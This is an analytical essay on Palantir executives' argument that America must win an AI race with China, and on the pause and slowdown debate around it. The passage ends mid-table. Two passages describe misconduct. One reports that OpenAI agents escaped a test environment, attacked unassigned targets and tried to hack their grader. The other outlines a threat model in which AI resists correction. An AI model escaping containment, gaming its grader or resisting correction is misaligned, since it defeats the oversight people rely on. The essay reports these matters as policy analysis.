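# Palantir on the AI Race with China and on AI Safety Concerns

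## Palantir, its two spokesmen and the AI safety debate

Palantir Technologies is an American software company whose customers include the US military, intelligence agencies and large businesses. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, have become prominent voices in the American debate over how fast AI should advance. They hold that the United States and China are in a race that one of them will win, that halting AI development would let an adversary win, and that people who warn of human extinction are mistaken or self-interested. Palantir's position in this debate is unusual because it makes a great deal of money from AI but doesn't train any of the models that the warnings are about.

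### What Palantir sells, and to whom

Palantir's software combines data that an organization keeps in separate systems. A navy, for example, may keep its supplier records, shipyard schedules and parts inventories in unconnected databases. The software links them in one shared picture of ships, parts and orders, with rules about who may see or change what. Since 2023, customers have also been able to connect that picture to large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT. A connected model can answer questions using the customer's own data, draft a document, or propose an action for a person to approve.

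Martin Peers of The Information wrote in August 2026 that Palantir "doesn't develop its own large language models" and makes its money from software that runs on top of other companies' AI. He added that its operations had generated $2.1 billion in cash in the first half of the year, while its capital expenditures were only $22 million. The builders of the largest models spend far more than that on data centers.

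Palantir does help customers alter existing models. Some developers publish their models openly, so anyone with the right tools can train them further on private data, which is called fine-tuning. Palantir sells this as "sovereign AI". Ryan Taylor, its chief revenue officer, gave investors several examples on a November 2026 call, transcribed in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said the defense contractor L3Harris fine-tuned open models on its own data and, in less than 48 hours, had one that outperformed the frontier model it had been using. The cost saving was 95% in preliminary results. Tampa General, a Florida hospital, is using the same approach to keep sensitive data on its own premises. Palantir selected these success stories itself, and the results are preliminary. But they show that Palantir both builds on the products of the companies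 that train the leading models and offers customers a way to do without them.

In the third quarter of 2026, the latest that Palantir has reported, the US government accounted for $953 million of its $2.31 billion in revenue, or about 41%. American companies brought in $984 million, the first time that US commercial revenue had exceeded government revenue (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Palantir's reliance on the government still hardly changed over the year, because government revenue rose 96%, exactly as fast as revenue overall. The share from customers outside the United States fell from roughly a quarter of revenue to about 16%.

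The government work is largely military. Fortune's coverage of the company's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call described a US Navy contract worth up to $448 million to modernize the shipbuilding supply chain. On the same call, Sankar said use of Maven, Palantir's AI platform for defense, was at "all-time highs" and that more US combatant commands were adopting it. Palantir also sells to foreign governments, and the French intelligence services renewed a three-year contract in December 2025. But Karp told investors that the company lacked the capacity for anything difficult outside America.

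### Karp and Sankar

Karp co-founded Palantir and is the far more visible of the two. He writes letters to shareholders, speaks on the quarterly earnings calls and gives frequent television interviews. His book with Nicholas Zamiska, *The Technological Republic* (2025), argues that the American technology industry should go back to working with the state on national defense.

Karp often combines business statements with political ones. Fortune (2026) quoted his August letter, in which he told shareholders that the business was compounding at a rate "we have never before witnessed". On the earlier fourth-quarter call, he moved from Palantir's growth figures to dividing the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", with America and China ahead of Canada and much of Europe. Fortune objected that he was treating sales in a uniquely favorable American defense market as proof that other countries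 were failing, when some of them buy slowly because they give more weight to privacy or prefer domestic suppliers. The objection is fair and worth remembering whenever Karp speaks on such occasions, because his listeners own the stock or are thinking of buying it, and arguing that the West must adopt AI faster also promotes his product.

Sankar, an early employee, makes his case mostly in essays, including one on effective altruism, and in online posts and interviews. He also speaks on the earnings calls. The two men agree on a good deal, but they write differently and have different targets, so a remark by one does not necessarily reflect the view of the other.

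### The terms of the debate

A *frontier lab* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Palantir is not one. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and several frontier labs are openly trying to build it. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which would include a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

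People who take the risk seriously disagree about the remedy. A *pause* is a halt to training more capable models. It is unilateral if one company or country stops alone, and conditional if it lasts only while others also stop. A *slowdown* means deliberately developing frontier models more slowly, without stopping. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this "pacing the frontier". Supporters and opponents often treat the two proposals as the same, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

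*Effective altruism*, or EA, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It has funded and staffed much AI safety work, so critics of that work often attack the movement too.

The fear of losing control begins with how developers make these systems. They train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and then test the result, so a model may pick up aims that nobody intended and still pass. Such aims do limited harm in a chatbot. The researchers who worry have in mind a system that makes long plans, acts on computers by itself and outmatches the people overseeing it. That system would probably achieve more of an unintended aim if nobody could switch it off, so it would have a reason to resist correction. Rapid progress makes this worse. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of July 2026, 1,386 employees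 of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading firms believe they may be close to automating AI research itself, with a "real risk" that capabilities then run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control them. Some direct evidence came that same month, when a group of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, attacked targets that nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei argued, as summarized by Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, that a more capable group with the same faults would have done far more. None of this makes catastrophe certain, and few of the researchers think it is. In a January 2026 essay reported by Semafor, Amodei warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, and called disaster plausible but not inevitable.

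### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The labs continued training. That July, Karp published an op-ed in *The New York Times* arguing that the United States should keep building AI for military use.

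Over the next three years, the warnings came increasingly from people inside the industry. Lichtenberg (2026) reviews the main ones in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. The employees' statement followed in July, after the OpenAI agents escaped. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to stop.

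Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week of September 7, 2026. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. On September 9 he told Fox News that self-improving AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade unless development slowed, and that an arms race "would be disastrous". The Daily Wire quoted the interview in an opinion piece hostile to him. Several of his former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

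Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's had drawn about 6 million. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument explains the difference, since more senior people had made it before. He points to the public mood, which had turned against data centers earlier in the year, and to repetition, which can make a claim seem more plausible. As he says, this can happen with a true warning as easily as with a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether the warning is true. The post did influence politicians. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

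The heads of the labs spoke on Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events, in Eastern time:

- At 10 a.m. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a 3,800-word essay asking the industry for a slowdown and not a pause.
- About an hour later Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains frontier models, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right."
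- At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". In an interview that came out the same day he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.
- At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct".

Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk did sign the 2023 letter, though he founded his own AI company within months.

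Some in the industry opposed a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said so two days before Amodei's essay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, spent the Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the talk of slowing down was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to suit itself, or "an election-season psyop". The midterm elections were about seven weeks away.

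Trump answered on Monday, September 14, in six posts on Truth Social. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. He ranked it above the Russia investigation and the "Global Warming Scam", according to the AFP report in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked why AI companies would want regulation that would bankrupt them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang later that day during a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Huang was on stage, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

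Alongside the mockery, Trump argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* quotes his shortest version of the argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, was due at the White House the following week.

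## The claim that either America or China will win the AI race

Karp had been making much the same case as Trump for at least twenty months. Pieced together from his statements and Sankar's, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives the country that leads in it decisive military and economic power.
2. Only the United States and China are in a position to lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks that come with an American one.
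4. The country that builds and adopts AI fastest will lead.
5. So the United States should go faster and accept more risk.

This claim is a strong version of the *AI arms race*, which describes AI development as a contest between rival states in which falling behind is dangerous. Someone can believe in such a contest without believing that either side will ever win it, and several of the objections depend on that difference.

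### Karp's statements, January 2025 to September 2026

In the last week of January 2025, an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in history. Karp told CNBC that week, in an interview that NBC Chicago also reported, that technology "is not inherently good" and could be a threat in an adversary's hands. He concluded that "we have to run harder, run faster, have an all-country effort". In June he told CNBC, "My general bias on AI is it is dangerous," and in the next sentence, "either we win or China will win," according to OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*. Karp treats the danger of AI as a reason for America to win the race.

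Karp made this claim most fully to Mike Allen of Axios in November 2025. Allen asked him to "go dark" and describe what could go wrong with AI. Karp said that many things could go wrong, but that "we need to absorb a lot of risk" because AI would go right or wrong either for America or for China. Axios quoted the call to absorb risk in its headline, *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025). Karp conceded that surveillance carried "huge dangers" but said "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead".

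Karp was willing to risk surveillance at home to keep China from leading, which is a weaker position than the one in the title of Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning*. UnHerd reported that he told Allen the authorities need some tracking to stop a suspected terrorist, but that extending it to normal citizens would be "surveillance of the kind that no one wants".

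Karp also told Allen that "the chance of world survival goes up" as America becomes more dominant. He dismissed Europe as "abysmal" at AI and said it had "given up on technology". These remarks about Europe and his division of the world into AI haves and have-nots are most of his support for the premise that only two countries can lead. In March 2026 the venture capital firm a16z posted a talk he had given at its Washington summit and titled it *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race*. The term "zero-sum", which means that whatever one side gains the other loses, is the firm's, but it fits what Karp had told CNBC.

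By September 2026 he was putting more weight on adoption. In a public conversation with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, he said he didn't think the AI revolution was "100 per cent good", but that "being left behind is probably the biggest danger now". IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026) also reports that he distinguished producing AI, where America has "an enormous advantage", from getting people to use it "without political insanity", which he thought might be easier for Japan, South Korea and China.

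### Deterrence in *The Technological Republic*

The main support for the premise about military power comes from Karp's book with Zamiska. In an adaptation that The Free Press published in February 2025, Karp and Zamiska argue that American military supremacy has helped deter war between great powers since 1945. They think software will be the weapon that secures the next such peace. They expect aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become accessories to AI, and swarms of cheap drones to soon find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. Yet the Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2% of its proposed budget of $886 billion.

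Karp and Zamiska therefore call for a new Manhattan Project, like the wartime program in which American scientists and the military built the atomic bomb. They see engineers' reluctance to do military work as the obstacle. OpenAI at first banned military uses of its models, and in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze reconnaissance images. Google withdrew and Palantir took over the work. The book argues that refusing would not prevent AI weapons, because adversaries will build them "whether or not we do". A short manifesto drawn from the book in April 2026 repeated the point, saying that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

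The adaptation's argument for deterrence is more careful than "either we win or China will win". It refers to "adversaries" in general and doesn't name China. Deterrence also doesn't require a winner, because two well-armed countries can deter each other if each expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. The weapons in question are also fairly specific. A government could buy many more drones and targeting systems without anyone training a more capable general model, so the case for military AI doesn't by itself support a race to superintelligence.

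### The shareholder letters

Palantir publishes a letter from Karp with each set of quarterly results, as its *Events* page shows. Palantir's head of communications told Fortune (2025) that she reads the letters before publication but "never" edits them.

Karp closed his February 2025 letter with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who attributed the rise of the West to "its superiority in applying organized violence". Sankar said more bluntly that quarter, "We are at war with China," according to The Stack. Karp's May letter quoted Saint Augustine, the Gospel of Matthew and Richard Nixon's speech to his staff on the day he resigned (Fortune, 2025). When Palantir reported its results in August, Karp warned in a separate press statement that America was ahead but "being so far ahead is often a danger zone", and that only an all-in national effort would keep it ahead (Fortune, 2025).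 In November he answered Yeats's line that the center cannot hold with "Today, America is the center, and it must hold", and called it a mistake to "casually proclaim the equality of all cultures".

Karp wrote more about certain risks of AI and data in his 2026 letters. In February he wrote that the best protection for private life is software that controls what officials may look at, so that the state sees "only what ought to be seen", in the passage reproduced by LexisNexis. This partly addresses the dangers of surveillance he had conceded in the Axios interview. In August he warned of "handing the creators of the language models the keys to their institutions", as The Stack reported. When the third-quarter results came out on November 2, he said sovereign AI was creating "the most dramatic dichotomy between haves and have nots" he had seen in 30 years of business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir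 CEO Karp* (2026) quotes him applying this to every institution, commercial as well as governmental, whereas in February the have-nots had been countries.

The passages reporters picked out of these letters focus far more on Western strength and American identity than on China's AI. The dangers Karp names in them are state intrusion and dependence on the model makers, and Palantir sells products to address both.

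### Sankar on power and data centers

Sankar agrees that there is a contest, but in the summer of 2026 he said the threat was domestic. "The only threat to AI generating prosperity for America is suicide, not homicide," he told Fox News Digital in an interview republished as *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026). By suicide he meant a shortage of electricity and the public backlash against data centers. Local opposition had already delayed or stopped some projects, and lawmakers in several states had proposed restrictions or moratoriums. Residents complained of noise and water use and feared they would pay for a bigger grid.

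His remedy is to spread existing AI. He cited a submarine-parts manufacturer that used it to cut production planning from two weeks to under an hour, which freed enough capacity for a third shift of workers. He compared the present to the early days of electricity, when the technology was available but businesses hadn't yet reorganized around it. He said the industry shouldn't "lose the plot in pining away for a machine god", his phrase for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

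Karp and Sankar both stress adoption, but Sankar's version relies on less of the race argument. If today's AI is powerful enough to make America richer and its factories more productive, America has reason to adopt it whatever China does. His example also doesn't depend on training a riskier model.

### Whether the race has a finish line

"Either we win or China will win" implies that the race has an end point. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in the national security publication Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that it doesn't. They write that the space race had a clear end point, the first Moon landing, whereas countries keep adding military AI capabilities and can copy each other's. In their view, a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission.

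AI companies have repeatedly copied one another's advances. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Competitors can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies.

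Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. A few firms and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those technologies depend on factories and unwritten know-how. They also accept that an American lead in AI is worth having. A defender of Karp could reply that the countries are still racing even if there is no finish, and that having to renew a lead every year is all the more reason not to stop. I think that is right, but it abandons the claim that either America or China will win. If the lead is a matter of degree, then so is its value, and the government can weigh that value against the risks of going faster, as it weighs benefits against risks for drugs or power plants.

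The race could have something like a finish if AI systems could improve AI themselves, because a small head start might then grow into a very large advantage. If capability then doubled every three months, a rival one year behind would have a sixteenth of the leader's capability for as long as both kept doubling. Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would go this way, since returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would become the limit. They may be right, but the employees who signed the July 2026 statement reported that leading firms think they may be close to automating AI research, so the possibility isn't remote.

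The argument that self-improvement could give one country a decisive lead is awkward for Palantir, because Sankar mocks the pursuit of a machine god and such a lead would require something close to one. Such self-improvement is also the scenario in which researchers most fear losing control. Faster self-improvement would make being first more valuable, but it would also leave less time to check the systems.

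### What a temporary lead would achieve

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what America would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. News that AGI was possible would set off an emergency program in Beijing, which could borrow, steal or imitate much of the method. In the meantime, America could sabotage Chinese research through hacking, seek a ban on rival systems and enforce it with air strikes, or placate China by sharing the technology. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and asks enthusiasts for the race to say which option they have in mind.

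Karp's book suggests a partial reply. It argues that the purpose of superior weapons is to keep enemies from attacking, and America can pursue that goal year after year without a plan to eliminate China's program. A year's head start could also help with defense, for example if American systems found and repaired weaknesses in power grids and military networks before anyone else could exploit them.

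But the book's own analogy suggests that the benefit of being first is limited. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Nearly all of the long peace that Karp and Zamiska describe came afterwards, when a hostile rival had the same weapon. They do credit American supremacy more broadly for that peace, and losing the nuclear race to Hitler would have been terrible. Gwern criticizes the Manhattan Project's leaders for not reconsidering once they knew that Germany had no serious program. Anyone who calls for a new Manhattan Project should at least be able to explain what happens when the other side catches up.

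### Whether talk of a race spurs China on

Karp and Zamiska assume that adversaries will develop military AI regardless of what America does. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that American behavior affects how hard China tries. Chinese officials also hear American executives say that the leader in AI will gain a permanent advantage. If they believe this and think China is behind, they can sensibly either speed up or try to stop the leader, for instance by disrupting the supply of advanced chips or moving against Taiwan. Either response would look to Washington like proof that the race was real. Arbel and Tokson make a similar point with the "security dilemma" of international relations, in which each state's defensive measures look like threats to the other and both end up less safe.

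The obvious reply is that China has its own reasons to want powerful AI and would pursue it even if American executives said nothing. Werner's essay describes a plausible mechanism but gives little evidence that speeches have influenced the Chinese government. Her examples are mostly responses to actions. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and set up a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. An interview with Karp probably provokes China much less than export controls do.

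Although China has a program, American conduct might still influence how fast or how recklessly China runs it. Werner believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, and she allows that alarm about China would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed while Washington lagged behind. She objects that this was not the situation in 2024, and it is not the situation in 2026 either.

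### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk

Most of the critics would prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but Karp's premise also depends on whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers America would accept to prevent it.

He claims that a Chinese lead in AI would deprive Americans of rights, but he doesn't explain how, given that American courts and legislatures would still exist. In a passage that Werner quotes, Sam Altman suggests that a dominant China could force companies in other countries to hand over user data. China might also use military coercion. Both are possible, but they require a lead big enough for China to dictate terms to a nuclear power, so they depend on the doubtful assumption that one country wins outright.

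The comparison also leaves out harms that would be the same whoever caused them. Karp told Allen that AI would go right or wrong for one country or the other. But if a company loses control of a superintelligent system, the company's nationality hardly matters. Arbel and Tokson call racing to build such a system "a race toward a brick wall". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has at least acknowledged the tradeoff explicitly. Arbel and Tokson quote him saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

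Karp's remark about world survival points to a better defense. A country that is comfortably ahead has the time to test its systems properly, which one level with its rival lacks, and American developers answer to courts, voters and a free press. This is a serious argument for having a lead, but it works only if the leader uses some of that lead to be cautious, and Karp advises absorbing more risk.

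### How large the American lead is

Which country is ahead depends on what one measures, but the clearest American advantage is in hardware and money. Werner wrote in 2024 that the United States stood out for having the capital, chips and engineering needed to train the best models and run them at scale. Arbel and Tokson agree that much of the lead rested on chips and capital before o1, but they think o1 shifted the competition toward better methods, where Chinese labs could innovate and not just follow. Werner also expected that China could still train advanced models on older chips despite export controls, though less efficiently.

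America and China are much closer in their knowledge of how to build the models. In August 2024, Werner put China about a year behind on public benchmarks, and soon after, DeepSeek responded to o1 in four months. Better methods can also make up for some of the missing hardware. Arbel and Tokson point out that the chip shortage has pushed Chinese labs to get more out of each chip.

Karp describes America's advantage in production as enormous, and he can say, as he did in August 2025, that those in the lead grow complacent, which does happen. But DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led him to recommend going faster, and so did America's large lead seven months later. If he recommends the same policy whether or not the race is close, his argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead, and he should explain how far ahead America would have to be before it could take more care.

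This evidence does less to weaken Sankar's worry about electricity. China is strong in electricity, and an American advantage in chips is worth less without enough power to run them. Even Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, think a lasting lead would come through energy, chip design and data centers. They want the government to develop these while keeping its safety rules, and Sankar, in arguing for more power plants, gives no reason why it couldn't do both.

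## The case against pausing AI

Karp began arguing against a pause less than three months after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter in 2023. In June, he told BBC Radio that studying AI while "allowing other people to win both on commercial areas and on the battlefield" was a bad strategy, according to the CNBC report reposted in Newsio's *Tech leaders are calling for an A.I. pause* (2023). He has since made the case in an op-ed, a written statement to senators, and a much-repeated remark. He concedes the most in the remark, where he accepts that a complete pause would be a good idea if America had no adversaries.

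### The 2023 op-ed

In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", published in *The New York Times* on July 25, 2023, Karp (2023) concedes a good deal to the people he is answering. He writes that even the programmers who build language models don't know how or why they work. He describes a problem that had defeated earlier models, in which GPT-4 had to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square. He also quotes a commentator in *Time* who expected a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth, and says that such concerns "are not unjustified". But he goes on to describe a different and smaller danger, that of connecting weapons to increasingly autonomous software.

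Karp nevertheless calls a halt "misguided", partly because he distrusts the people asking for it, but mainly because America's adversaries would carry on. He writes that hesitation over military AI, "perceived or otherwise", "will be punished". He takes the reasoning from Thomas Schelling, an American game theorist who studied how threats work. A state can bargain with an enemy only if the enemy expects to be hurt, so it needs both the weapons and a visible willingness to use them. The employee protests at Google and Microsoft worry Karp so much because rivals can read about them too and may doubt that willingness.

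The op-ed opens with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and closes with Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to look into building one. Karp quotes Oppenheimer's remark that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they build it and argue about what to do with it only once it works. Karp mentions Oppenheimer's later remorse but still favors building first. This was possible with the bomb because a finished bomb sits in storage until somebody decides to use it. The researchers who want a pause fear a system that acts by itself and resists correction, and arguing about such a system once it works might be too late. The analogy also omits that, from 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests and later missiles while they were still adversaries.

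Karp does ask for safeguards, including technical and legal "guardrails" on the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to electrical grids, defense and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He also wants people and software to work together so that the machine stays "subordinate to its creator", which is close to the goal of alignment researchers. The guardrails would restrict what a model can reach, not how capable it is, and such barriers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. Controlling which software can access which data is also much of what Palantir sells. Karp acknowledges in the op-ed that the company "has a stake in this debate", and Fortune's *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (2023) pointed this out at the time.

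In December 2023, Karp repeated the argument to a Senate forum, writing in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that "we cannot pause our efforts" (Karp, 2023). He said a pause would be unwise, because adversaries "do not share our reservations", and also impossible. He didn't explain why it would be impossible. If he meant that nobody could make every lab comply, that would count against any pause, including one that both countries had agreed to.

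The safeguards in the Senate statement are more detailed. Karp supports human oversight of military AI, sector-specific rules, and constant testing in realistic conditions. He also asked Congress to raise AI's share of the defense budget from about 0.2% to 1%, or $8.42 billion, and to make the Pentagon buy commercial AI software wherever available, which would help Palantir.

### Whether a case for military AI answers the 2023 letter

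Most of Karp's op-ed doesn't rebut the 2023 letter's call for a six-month halt in training, because nearly everything he defends could have continued during the halt. The Pentagon could have bought drones, connected GPT-4 to its own databases and kept using Palantir's targeting software. A country that did all this while its labs paused would hardly have looked reluctant to fight.

Karp's argument also assumes that better general models soon lead to better weapons. In 2023 this was largely a forecast, but it has proved fairly accurate. By March 2026, Palantir's Maven was running with Anthropic's model Claude during the war with Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars*. Halting frontier training would therefore delay later improvements to a system that American forces use in combat.

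It is unclear how much the delay would matter, because the military would keep the models it had, and Karp complained to the senators that America was "not taking full advantage" of the technology it already possessed. If slow adoption is what holds the military back, a few months without a new frontier model would do it little harm. This objection doesn't apply to his BBC remark, which was about commerce as well as war, but there he asserted the point without supporting it.

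### "If we didn't have adversaries"

Karp later said that he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely" if America had no adversaries, "but we do".

It is unclear where and when Karp made the remark. The English wording appears in gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), an AI-generated article of March 13, which credits a post on X by the AI commentator Rohan Paul and dates that post to May 28, 2025. Karp had given CNBC an interview the day before the article came out, but Gizmodo's account of that interview does not mention a pause. The remark circulated again in China on September 13, in Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026). Neither article identifies the original recording, and both may come from the same clip, so the quotation is secondhand. Karp was not answering Amodei's September call for a slowdown, since the remark was already circulating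 in March.

It is at any rate consistent with what he has said on the record. On TBPN, a live technology talk show, he called AI "clearly a dangerous technology" and said that its primary justification had to be the contest with China. Written out as an argument, the remark goes like this:

1. AI is dangerous enough that America should stop developing it completely if it has no adversaries.
2. America has adversaries, and they would continue if it stopped.
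3. Letting them take the lead would be worse than the danger of going on.
4. So America should not stop.

Karp's conclusion depends on the second half of premise 2, which he leaves unstated. If China stopped as well, it would not take the lead, and the reason for refusing to pause would disappear. The argument therefore rules out a unilateral pause but not a joint one. It even gives Karp a reason to seek an agreement with China, because by premise 1 he would welcome a complete pause if the rivalry allowed it. In Sina Finance's version, he adds that people who advocate a pause are out of touch with reality and are in effect saying that the adversary should win. That is a fair criticism of people who want America to stop alone for a long time, but not of those who want both countries to stop.

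He told TBPN that there are only "two relevant powers", America and China, with India and the Middle East as possible later entrants. If so, a pause needs the consent of just two governments for now, far fewer than most treaties need. That would weaken an objection he could raise, that America has other adversaries who would not sign any agreement.

On the same show, Karp said AI is dangerous because it will probably take people's jobs, especially white-collar ones, and he expected a political revolt against the technology companies. Those are serious harms, but few people would stop a technology completely to prevent them. If Karp means premise 1 literally, he must think the danger is very large, and then premise 3 needs much more support than he gives it.

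The gentic.news article adds a second argument to the remark, that American growth now depends heavily on investment in AI infrastructure. The wording seems to be Paul's, not Karp's. Unlike the argument about adversaries, this one would also count against an agreed pause, since investors would lose money whether or not China had stopped.

### Amodei's slowdown

Amodei (2026) accepts much of Karp's reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that refusing to build AI might leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he calls building it too fast "reckless". He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. The risks he names include loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption.

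"Progress will still seem fast," he adds, and that is easy to believe. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that one group had concluded Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. If the group is right, Anthropic could cut its pace by a quarter and still develop AI 1.5 times as fast as in 2025. Critics can fairly take the same figure as a sign that the call for a slowdown had not yet slowed Anthropic.

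Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, was about legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- The models must undergo testing and audits.
- Evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
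- The industry paces the frontier more generally.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also revealed a delay in Anthropic's own training. Karp's objection hardly applies to a delay at one company, because OpenAI and Google can keep America ahead while Anthropic waits.

The argument against pausing applies much more strongly to the speed limit, because a limit that bound only American companies could let China automate AI research first.

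Amodei and Karp disagree most deeply about whether the risk is fixed. In his remark about adversaries, Karp takes the danger of AI as given and weighs it against the danger of falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with set odds of disaster. He thinks that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is right, America could be ahead of China and still develop AI more carefully.

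Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint has some merit. A slowdown is worth its drawbacks only if the extra months make the systems much safer, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much safer each month would make them.

### How much of the lead a delay would use up

Other proposals differ in how much delay they involve and what they require of China. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would not slow America enough to make it lose the race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied to Amodei that America's lead is too short for a long slowdown and that America therefore needs a deal with China. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, favors a conditional unilateral pause. A country could do this by stopping first and announcing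 that it will resume unless the other side stops too.

Suppose, for example, that America is eight months ahead, meaning that China will need eight months to reach America's current level. That is halfway between the four months DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's o1 and the one-year lead Werner estimated in 2024. Suppose also that both countries otherwise advance at the same speed, and that nothing America does changes China's speed. America's remaining lead is then eight months, minus the progress America gives up, plus the progress China gives up.

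| Policy | Months America gives up | Months China gives up | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that slow American work by 5% for a year | 0.6 | 0 | 7.4 months |
| Conditional pause; China doesn't join, and America resumes after three months | 3 | 0 | 5 months |
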